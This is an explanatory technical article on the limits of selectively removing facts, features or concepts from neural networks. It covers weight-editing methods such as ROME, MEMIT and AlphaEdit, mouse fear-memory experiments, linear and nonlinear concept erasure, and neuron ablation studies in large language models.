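*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ*k*ₑ).

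Λ is the scaled difference between the new value and the current one. *C* is a table of how the numbers in the layer's keys vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions common in other keys. Of all the changes that store the new value exactly, this one adds the least squared error to the other stored pairs.

In the two-weight memory, *C*⁻¹*k*₂ is (0, 1.25), which has no overlap with *k*₁. If the engineer requests the answer 0 for item 2, the formula changes the weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.75), which overcorrects. Requesting 0.6 instead gives (1, 0), the correct removal. The formula therefore removes an item exactly only if the engineer already knows what the memory's answer would be without it.

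People rarely use ROME to delete facts. Most edits overwrite a fact with another one, and the usual tests check for the new answer. On CounterFact, a test set of false facts that accompanied ROME, an edit typically counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, "Seattle" could still be a close second. To delete the fact, an engineer would need the value that the layer would produce if the model had never learned where the Space Needle is. Choosing that value raises the problem of belief revision again.

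MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, makes many edits at once. It gives up the demand that each new value be stored exactly and balances the errors on new facts against the errors on old ones. The change is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where *K*₁ contains the new keys and *R* the differences between the new values and the current ones. *C*₀ represents the old keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J.

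A real layer is only roughly a memory of this kind, but a small experiment in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) supports the comparison. In a toy transformer, prompts with the same answer had similar keys and values, while a very different fact had a clearly different key and value. Cases like items 1 and 2 above, which have similar keys and the same answer, may therefore be common.

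### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should often change others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of these consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, or of "Prince Roger Nelson", his full name. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same.

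One study tested the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND on language models with up to 20 billion parameters. It counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average scores ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. The methods did well with other names for the same subject but badly with many logical consequences of the edited fact. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which have more related facts.

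The most worrying result for selective removal is GPT-2 XL's low accuracy on facts that the edit should have left alone, such as who Prince's mother was. Accuracy on these was 37.6 per cent after ROME edits and 39.1 per cent after MEMIT edits. This may be because ROME computes the key from the subject's name, so every fact about Prince in the edited layer has almost the same key. Replacing the value for that key can change any of them, and the only direct protection is the check on how the model completes "Prince is a".

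Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers that the model LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Most were new gaps or errors rather than old facts that had failed to update. LLaMA gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, an answer such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and a different wrong or irrelevant answer in the other 34.5 per cent.

When the experimenters left LLaMA's weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that", its average score was 29 points higher than with ROME. Since the model could infer many of the fact's consequences from the prompt, much of the failure after editing is due to the edit and not to the model's reasoning. However, adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't remove anything from the network.

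*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" mainly to mean an unwanted change to other facts stored in the model, and argues that these changes arise mostly from correlations between the facts' internal representations. The problem remains unsolved. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes another remedy and cites work from the same year on predicting which facts an edit will disturb.

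### What happens after many edits

A single ROME edit usually succeeds, with 99.8 per cent accuracy on the edited question in one test on GPT-2 XL. But damage accumulates over many successive edits. In the MEMIT paper, after ROME added 10,000 facts to GPT-J one at a time, the model answered only 21 per cent of the edited questions correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27 to 0.9 per cent. When MEMIT added all 10,000 facts in one batch, the model scored 96.7 per cent on the edited questions and 26.6 per cent on the unrelated ones.

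MEMIT loses much of this advantage when edits are made one at a time, as corrections to a working model usually would be. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J one at a time. The model's performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily, although ROME made it forget almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT did.

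Some damage is unavoidable once the two-weight memory stores a third item, with key (0, 1). The first weight alone determines item 1's answer and the second alone determines item 3's, so any change to the weights that alters item 2's answer must also alter at least one of the others. With the new key included in *C*, using ROME's formula to lower item 2's answer by 1 also lowers item 1's by 0.6 and item 3's by 0.8.

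Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out the general rule for ROME's formula. After a series of edits, the value stored for an old key *k*ⱼ has shifted by

Σᵢ *p*(*k*ᵢ, *k*ⱼ) δᵢ, where *p*(*k*ᵢ, *k*ⱼ) = *k*ᵢᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ / *k*ᵢᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the change that edit *i* made to its own value, and *p* measures how much of that change leaks to the old key. If *p* is zero, the edit does no harm to the item stored under the old key. For *p* to be zero, the two keys must be at right angles after whitening, a transformation that rescales the keys to spread them equally across all directions. Two items in two weights always meet this condition if their keys point in different directions. With more items than dimensions, not every pair can meet it.

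Hu and colleagues measured *p* between 128 facts in 11 language models and found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, and generally closer in larger models. This suggests that edits should interfere less in larger models, though some interference should always remain.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples pairs the Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, *p* between the two names was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1. Editing that layer to make Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would also make Bukovsky one. The researchers attribute this to the facts being closely related, since both men spoke Russian.

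Spelling is a simpler explanation. The two surnames probably end in the same token, and GPT-J's first MLP processes each token before attention has added information from earlier tokens. If the researchers read the key at the last token, as ROME does, the two names would have identical keys whatever the men had in common. A shared last token would also explain another pair with a value of 1, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". ROME edits middle layers, where the keys carry more context, so this example probably exaggerates the danger.

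Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. The formula shows that edits must interfere when keys overlap, but not that this interference must make repeated editing fail. The overlaps average about zero, so the shifts from different edits could partly cancel.

### Editing in unused directions

An editor could avoid the interference by changing the weights only in directions that the other keys don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *AlphaEdit*. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looked for their null space, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. A matrix *P* removes every part of an edit Δ that lies outside this space. If *K*₀ contains the keys to protect, then Δ*PK*₀ = 0, so the layer's output for those keys is exactly the same after the edit.

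If an editor protects only item 1 in the two-weight memory, *P* allows any change to the second weight and none to the first. That is enough to edit item 2. But if the editor also protects item 3, *P* allows no change to either weight.

AlphaEdit's proof is correct, but *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that its main assumption usually fails in real layers, because the protected keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the keys use it less than a chosen cutoff, so each edit leaks a small amount into the protected facts. During 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the leak grew and was often larger than MEMIT's.

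AlphaEdit nevertheless worked much better than earlier methods in its original tests. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same Llama 3 model, in sequence. A model that ranked the old and new answers at random would score about 50 per cent in the first column of results:

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | New answer preferred when rephrased (%) | Neighbouring facts intact (%) |
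|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Even AlphaEdit lost more than 20 percentage points on neighbouring facts, which concern subjects closely related to the edited one. Its guarantee covers only keys in the protected sample, which may not include a neighbour's key.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed these results and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer:

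| Model | After 2,000 edits (%) | After 5,000 edits (%) | After 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

GPT-J's recovery is odd, because 5,000 further edits should not repair a damaged network. Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. It also casts some doubt on the figures at 5,000 edits. But there is other evidence of damage. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, although a bug in the published code may be partly responsible.

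AlphaEdit worked on the newer model Qwen2.5 but not on Gemma 2, where only 45 per cent of edits succeeded. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before using it, which may break the method's assumption that a change to the weights has a proportional effect. Edits to Phi-3 also failed, but the model barely distinguished true answers from false ones in this test even before editing.

Liu and colleagues restore a penalty for leakage and protect earlier edits as well as the original facts. They prove that accounting for earlier edits reduces the total change to the weights, as long as the edits don't conflict. With both changes, their method remained effective after 10,000 edits, by which point earlier methods had typically failed. This supports the view that interference causes much of the damage. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), two other recent methods, EvoEdit and LOKI, also extend null-space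 editing to long sequences of edits.

All of these methods were designed to write facts, and a null-space edit is especially unlike subtraction. It leaves the weights unchanged in every direction that the protected keys use heavily, so whatever those weights contributed to the old answer stays in place, and the edit cancels it using the other directions. Some of that contribution may rightly come from other facts, like the 0.6 that item 1 gives to item 2. But some may be a trace of the fact the engineer wanted to remove, in which case the edit works more like the fifth hidden unit an engineer could add to Network A.

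### Erasing one of two fears in mice

Experiments on mice have come closer to subtracting a single memory. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) taught mice to fear two tones by pairing each with an electric shock, five hours apart. Mice freeze when frightened, so the time a mouse spends motionless shows how much it fears a tone. According to JST (2018), the Japanese agency that funded the work, the two memories shared neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region involved in fear, but used different neurons in the auditory cortex, which processes sound.

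The team first looked for a way to erase a single fear completely. They played the tone to reactivate the memory, then injected drugs into the amygdala. Anisomycin, which blocks protein production, reduced freezing. To test whether the memory could still be recovered, the researchers used light to stimulate the nerve endings that carried the tone's signal, and the mice still froze. Only the combination of anisomycin and a peptide called tat-beclin stopped the mice from freezing to both the tone and the light.

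In mice that feared both tones, the same combination erased the fear of whichever tone the researchers had just played and spared the other. The team also used a more direct method. They made the neurons that carried the 7 kHz tone sensitive to light, then weakened those neurons' synapses in the amygdala with 900 slow light pulses (described in the supplementary materials). The mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the 2 kHz tone, even though both fears depended on shared amygdala neurons.

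Weakening synapses with light may not erase a memory, though. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* describes an earlier experiment by Nabavi and colleagues in which slow pulses of light switched off an artificially created fear and fast pulses switched it back on. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports the same for fear of a real tone. The slow pulses reduced freezing for up to 14 days but did not change the animals' fear of the place where they had received the shocks. Fast pulses then restored the fear of the tone. They may have revived a trace that survived elsewhere, or written the memory again in synapses that the researchers had already marked.

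In terms of the two-weight memory, the tones' keys were almost at right angles. The supplementary materials show that the tones activated largely different groups of cortical neurons, with a few cells in common. Each fear therefore had mostly its own synapses onto the shared amygdala neurons, so weakening one set hardly affected the other.

Neurons shared by two memories seem to link them. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram*, a review, describes experiments in which silencing these neurons stopped one memory from triggering the other but left both intact. How such groups of neurons relate to changes at individual synapses "remains incompletely understood", according to *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines*, published in January 2026. Two feared tones that activated mostly the same cortical neurons would be a harder test of selective removal, because weakening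 the synapses they shared should reduce fear of both.

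## Can one feature be removed when features share directions?

Engineers can also edit a network's activations rather than its weights. Each time the network processes an input, they change one layer's activations before the next layer uses them. If the network represents a feature as a direction, the obvious edit is to delete the part of the activations that lies along that direction, which also deletes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

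### Two features at an angle

Suppose that in a layer with two units, feature B points along (1, 0) and feature A along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them, *r*, is 0.6. Projecting out B sets the first coordinate to zero. This removes B completely, but it also shrinks A to (0, 0.8), reducing its squared length from 1 to 0.64. In general, A keeps a fraction 1 − *r*² of its squared length.

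A slanted projection avoids this loss by sliding every activation parallel to B until it reaches the line through A. B slides to zero, and A doesn't move because it is already on the line. But the activation (0, 1) slides to (0.75, 1), which is 25 per cent longer. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that deletes B and leaves A unchanged must stretch some activation by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *r*²), and that a slanted projection achieves this minimum.

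| Cosine *r* | Squared length of A after projecting out B | Smallest possible stretch if A stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | impossible |

The map also amplifies any noise and other features in the layer that lie along the direction it stretches. If A and B point in the same or exactly opposite directions, any linear map that deletes B also deletes A.

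Tolerating some error doesn't help much when the two directions are close. By an inequality from the same proof, deleting B completely moves A by at least 72 per cent of its length if *r* is 0.99 and the map can at most double the length of any activation.

### When the other features fill the space

When a layer has more features than units, a linear edit may also be unable to remove one feature without changing others, even if no two features are close. In the pentagon from "Toy Models of Superposition", five features share a plane. Suppose an editor wants to delete feature 1 and keep features 2 and 3. Every point in the plane, including feature 1, is a weighted sum of the directions for features 2 and 3. A linear map that leaves those two directions unchanged also leaves every weighted sum of them unchanged, so it can't delete feature 1.

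The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If the directions of the features to be kept span the space, so that every activation is a weighted sum of them, the only linear map that leaves all those features unchanged is the identity, which changes nothing. Exact linear removal of one feature is therefore impossible, much as it was for the two-weight memory once it stored a third item.

Nearly exact removal may still do little damage to other features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so projecting out one of them removes about 0.02 per cent of the other's squared length. The damage is serious for features that lie close to the deleted one, and those may well be related to it. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together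 and can occupy similar directions. The overlap usually helps the network, because each feature strengthens the reading of the other, but it also means that projecting out "Christmas" would weaken "December".

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, avoid some of this damage in image classifiers. To remove the cat class, they average a layer's activations over the cat pictures and over the pictures in each other class. They subtract from the cat average the weighted sum of the other averages that comes closest to it, and treat only the remainder as specific to cats. Then they change the next layer's weights so that it responds less to that remainder. If almost nothing remains, they leave the layer alone.

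At full strength, the edited layer would respond to the average cat exactly as it does to the closest mixture of the averages for dogs, deer and the other classes. Its response to the average dog wouldn't change, but its response to individual dog pictures could. On several image data sets, the results were closer to those of a retrained network than the results of some earlier methods were. The approach depends on having spare dimensions. Nine class averages can't span a layer with more than nine units, but if a language model has more features than units, the part of one feature's direction that can't be built from the others may well be zero.

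### Decoding, deleting and re-encoding

The spanning argument applies only to linear maps. A nonlinear editor can identify which features are active, set one to zero, and compute the activations that the others would produce.

A nonlinear edit can remove one of two features even when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activation is *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of features A and B and are never negative. The editor replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When only one feature is present at a time, this deletes B and keeps A, which no linear map could do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares decoders for the same arrangement. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but even the best linear decoder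 leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

The method fails when different inputs produce the same activations. If A is present at 0.6 and B at 0.3, the activation is 0.3, the same as for A alone at 0.3. Deleting B should raise the activation to 0.6 in the first case and leave it at 0.3 in the second, but an edit based only on the activation must treat both cases the same way.

The pentagon has the same ambiguity. Features 1 and 3 at full strength together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. To delete feature 1, an editor should change this activation to feature 3 if features 1 and 3 produced it, but leave it unchanged if feature 2 did. If only one feature is ever present at a time, this problem doesn't arise, because each of the five arrows has its own direction. The editor can then delete feature 1 exactly, even though the other four span the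 plane.

Decoding therefore requires that no two permitted combinations of features produce the same activations. If at most *k* features are active at once, this holds when no direction in any set of 2*k* feature directions is a weighted sum of the others. Two combinations produce the same activations only if their difference, a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions, is zero, and the condition rules this out. The condition requires a layer with at least 2*k* dimensions, so the two-dimensional pentagon meets it for one active feature but not for two.

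The editor also has to know the feature directions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics behind this kind of decoding, assumes they are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. Researchers usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that such an autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several, so deleting one piece would leave the others. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an editor has the directions the network uses.

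### Silencing an output instead

If two features share a direction, an engineer can suppress only the output for the unwanted feature and leave the shared representation unchanged. Samanta and colleagues compared this with deleting the direction in their small autoencoder, which stores 16 features in four dimensions. They trained 1,500 versions, 100 at each of 15 angles between features A and B. Each feature was present in about a tenth of the inputs.

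Their detection score, which runs from 0.5 to 1, is known as AUROC. It is the probability that B's output is higher for a random input that contains B than for one that doesn't, counting ties as half. The table gives averages for 30 additional models in which A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions:

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
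| Delete the shared direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Train B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the direction more than doubled the error for A. Given how often and how strongly A occurs, an output that always gave A's average value would have an error of about 0.038. The edited network did worse than that, so its output for A had become useless. Silencing B left A's error unchanged because each output has its own weights and the experimenters had frozen the shared representation.

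The last row shows that the network didn't have to lose any ability to detect B to meet the silencing objective. Samanta and colleagues prove that, with the representation frozen, dividing the best possible output for B by 17 fully satisfies the objective. The smaller output still ranks inputs in the same order. In practice, however, training pushed B's score below zero, where the output unit cuts it off.

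In all 100 of the original models with opposite directions, B still raised its own score below the cut-off, so restoring the output's bias recovered much of the detection, increasing AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B. Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.811 when A and B were at right angles, so the result didn't depend on them sharing an axis.

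Another attempted repair shows why testers also need inputs that lack the removed feature. When the experimenters replaced B's hidden score with its absolute value, the output increased, but it was higher for A alone than for B alone. As a result, the AUROC was 0.159, much worse than guessing. A tester who tried only inputs with B would have concluded that the detector was working again.

Recovery also depended on the network's design. Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.538 when the network had an extra trainable layer before the output. With a smooth output function instead of a sharp cut-off, silencing reduced the output to about a twentieth of its usual size, but the detection AUROC stayed at 0.851 without any repair.

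### How the other outputs weaken a feature

A frozen representation can't lose B, so Samanta and colleagues next let the representation change. Starting from the silenced models, they trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's arrow fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, even though nothing in this training penalised B's output. When they repeated the training with B removed from the inputs, the arrow stayed at exactly 0.2. Training only B's output, with the penalty still in place, shortened the arrow only to 0.176.

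B occurred independently of the other features, so its contribution to the shared code couldn't help the network predict them and only disturbed their outputs. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that this disturbance adds an error proportional to the square of B's contribution, wherever the other outputs are sensitive to it. Training that reduces the other outputs' error therefore shrinks B's contribution. In this case, losing B improved the other outputs, whose average error fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152.

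After the silencing, a linear probe could hardly detect B, with an AUROC of 0.508. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before, so a faint trace of B remained. Adding noise of about a tenth of the activations' usual size reduced that score to 0.506, so the trace was fragile.

These figures can't replace measurements on a language model. The experimenters knew every feature in advance and in most cases set the directions of A and B themselves. In 30 models that learned their own directions, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658. Nearly opposite pairs arose in 116 of 240 training runs when A and B never occurred together, but in only 13 of 240 when they occurred independently.

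The features of real text are also related to each other. If Christmas helps a network predict December, training it to keep December could preserve part of Christmas instead of weakening it. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models works as it does in their autoencoder. But a toy model can refute a general rule, such as the assumption that a feature must be gone if it no longer appears in the output. The limits on linear maps apply beyond the toy model, to any layer that represents features as directions.

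### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Researchers who work on concept erasure instead try to stop classifiers from detecting a concept, such as a person's gender, in the activations, while changing the activations as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely studied method called least-squares concept erasure. It guarantees that no linear classifier trained on the edited activations can predict the concept better than one that always gives the same answer.

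"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that linear classifiers cannot learn a concept from a model's activations if and only if the average activation is the same for inputs with and without the concept. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so equal averages give both groups the same average score. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change. It whitens the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the direction that separates the two averages, and reverses the whitening. The result is usually an oblique projection, and for a yes-or-no concept it removes only one dimension.

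The side effects can be small. When LEACE removed gender from one language model's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

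An earlier erasure method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 that a model would get from word frequencies alone. Much of SAL's damage was therefore avoidable. The test can't show how much of the remaining damage came from losing part-of-speech information, which a language model presumably needs, and how much came from damage to other knowledge.

LEACE is not guaranteed to preserve any particular feature. In the autoencoders where A and B pointed in opposite directions, it raised the error for A to 0.0440, almost as much as deleting the direction did.

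LEACE also doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent, with each pair equally likely. The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing. But a classifier that multiplies the two numbers can still detect the concept perfectly, because the product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

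In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four image networks on photographs of celebrities. They took 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and used LEACE to erase one attribute of each pair. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier predicted the erased attribute with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new photographs, where the averages need not match perfectly, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, and a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

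### When the concept is related to something useful

He and colleagues also studied X-rays from a hospital that wants to share its network's activations so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung. The same activations reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which the hospital would rather keep private. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so 88 per cent of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one.

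Suppose a diagnostic score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It then averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, which can be done by lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube then scores 0.23, while one with a collapsed lung and no tube still scores 1. The score is now less useful for diagnosis, and among patients with the same diagnosis it reveals who has a tube.

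He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. If the concept and the diagnosis are related, no edit can preserve a linear signal for the diagnosis while hiding the concept from linear classifiers both across all patients and among those with the same diagnosis. On real X-rays, LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, and the best attack could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771.

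Their alternative removes only the information in the activations about the tube that goes beyond what the diagnosis already implies. Diagnosis then scored 0.865 and the attack 0.767, so the hospital would keep most of the diagnostic value with about the same protection within each diagnosis. But anyone who learns the diagnosis could still guess who has a tube. The hospital has to decide whether that guess counts as knowledge to be removed before it chooses an eraser.

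Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, choose the slant of the projection to suit a particular task. Their method, SPLICE, removes the concept's direction and exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and the task. For one concept and one task, this works unless their directions coincide after whitening, which is the same exception as *r* = ±1 for two features.

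The slant doesn't always matter, however. They prove that if an engineer retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without penalising large weights, all projections that delete the same direction lead to the same predictions, because the classifier adjusts to the slant. SPLICE's advantage therefore appears mainly when the rest of the network stays fixed, as it usually does when someone edits a language model's activations.

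### How much could a perfect eraser keep?

Perfect erasure leaves no statistical trace of the concept that any classifier, linear or not, could use. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfect erasure can preserve at most H(*X*|*A*) of information about the original activations, where H(*X*|*A*) is the uncertainty about the activation *X* that remains once the concept *A* is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that each one occurs either only with the concept or only without it.

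If there are eight equally likely activations, four from biographies of men and four from biographies of women, identifying one of them takes three bits of information. Gender accounts for one bit, so a perfect eraser can keep at most two. It can reach this limit by pairing each activation for a man with one for a woman and replacing both with the same new activation, which removes only the information about gender.

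However, any pairing of this kind keeps two bits, including one that gives male doctors and female pilots the same activation. Nobody could then tell those doctors from those pilots, even though the eraser kept as much information as possible. The bound limits how much information can survive, but an engineer also cares which information survives and whether the rest of the network can use it. The paper adds that some data may not allow an eraser to reach the bound.

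*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described erasure against nonlinear classifiers as largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier methods had been applied. Their method, Obliviator, gradually changes the activations to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear relationships. After Obliviator was applied, the classifiers they tried performed at about chance.

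A nonlinear classifier might still recover the concept. The LEACE paper conjectures that blocking every nonlinear attack without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could encode a concept like a cipher, which an eraser would have to break to find what to delete. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers, but only under certain conditions. Its method trains a network to re-encode the activations as a code that is independent of the concept but can reconstruct the originals when combined with it. The guarantee depends on the training achieving that independence.

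Akbari and colleagues also found that erasing gender from biographies reduced the accuracy of predicting professions less in Llama and DeepSeek models than in the older BERT and GPT-2. In the DeepSeek model, when the eraser was fitted using the correct professions, erasure that was complete by their tests lowered accuracy only a little. They attribute the smaller losses to better separation of gender and profession in the newer models. If so, part of the damage in older models came from how those models stored gender and profession, not from a real-world link between the two.

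## Does switching off parts of a language model remove one kind of knowledge?

An engineer who doesn't know which directions a language model uses can still switch off whole parts of it and see what it can no longer do. The parts are usually attention heads or neurons (here, the middle units of a layer's MLP). A model with 24 billion parameters can have 1.3 million such neurons, so the engineer first has to work out which ones matter for a task.

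### Choosing neurons and switching them off

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, choose neurons using pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They run the model on both and give each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. If the activation is 2.0 for 86 + 15 and 0.5 for 86 + 16, and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron scores 0.6. A neuron that responds identically to both problems scores zero, however much the model depends on it. The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value from the alternative problem, so the experimenters don't have to test a million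 neurons one by one.

The simplest way to switch off the chosen neurons is to set their activations to zero, but this can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that unusual state may cause some of the damage. Experimenters can instead set each neuron to its average activation, or swap in its activation on the alternative problem. Han and colleagues mainly use the swap.

Switching off enough neurons will harm any model, so experimenters need to compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random. They also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty, because damage tends to show up first in harder tasks, as it did in Lashley's rats.

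### Forty-six tasks in four domains

People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) use such cases to distinguish knowledge of a language's rules from the ability to use language in the world. They suggest that, to use language as people do, a model might need separate mechanisms for the rules.

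Han and colleagues tested for such a division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. The language tasks mostly test grammar, and the formal ones test arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float, and the social tasks involve inferring what someone feels or believes. Average accuracy before ablation ranged from 81 to 85 per cent across the four domains.

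For each task, the researchers selected the top-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. They then switched off one task's neurons and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks:

| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks | Overlap with tasks in the same domain (%) | Overlap with tasks in other domains (%) | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
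|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap averaged 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent between domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, this is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 between domains. Two sets of that size drawn at random from two million neurons would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore use largely different neurons, but they share far more of them than chance would produce.

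Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. Formal reasoning strongly affects the first average because it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counts equally, that average falls to 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

As a control, the researchers ablated neurons selected for other domains rather than random neurons. This is arguably a stricter control, since those neurons matter for something. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the researchers ablated neurons selected for other language tasks, but only 0.4 points when they ablated the same number selected for other domains. The reverse held for formal reasoning. Because of this double dissociation, the results can't be due to one domain being fragile.

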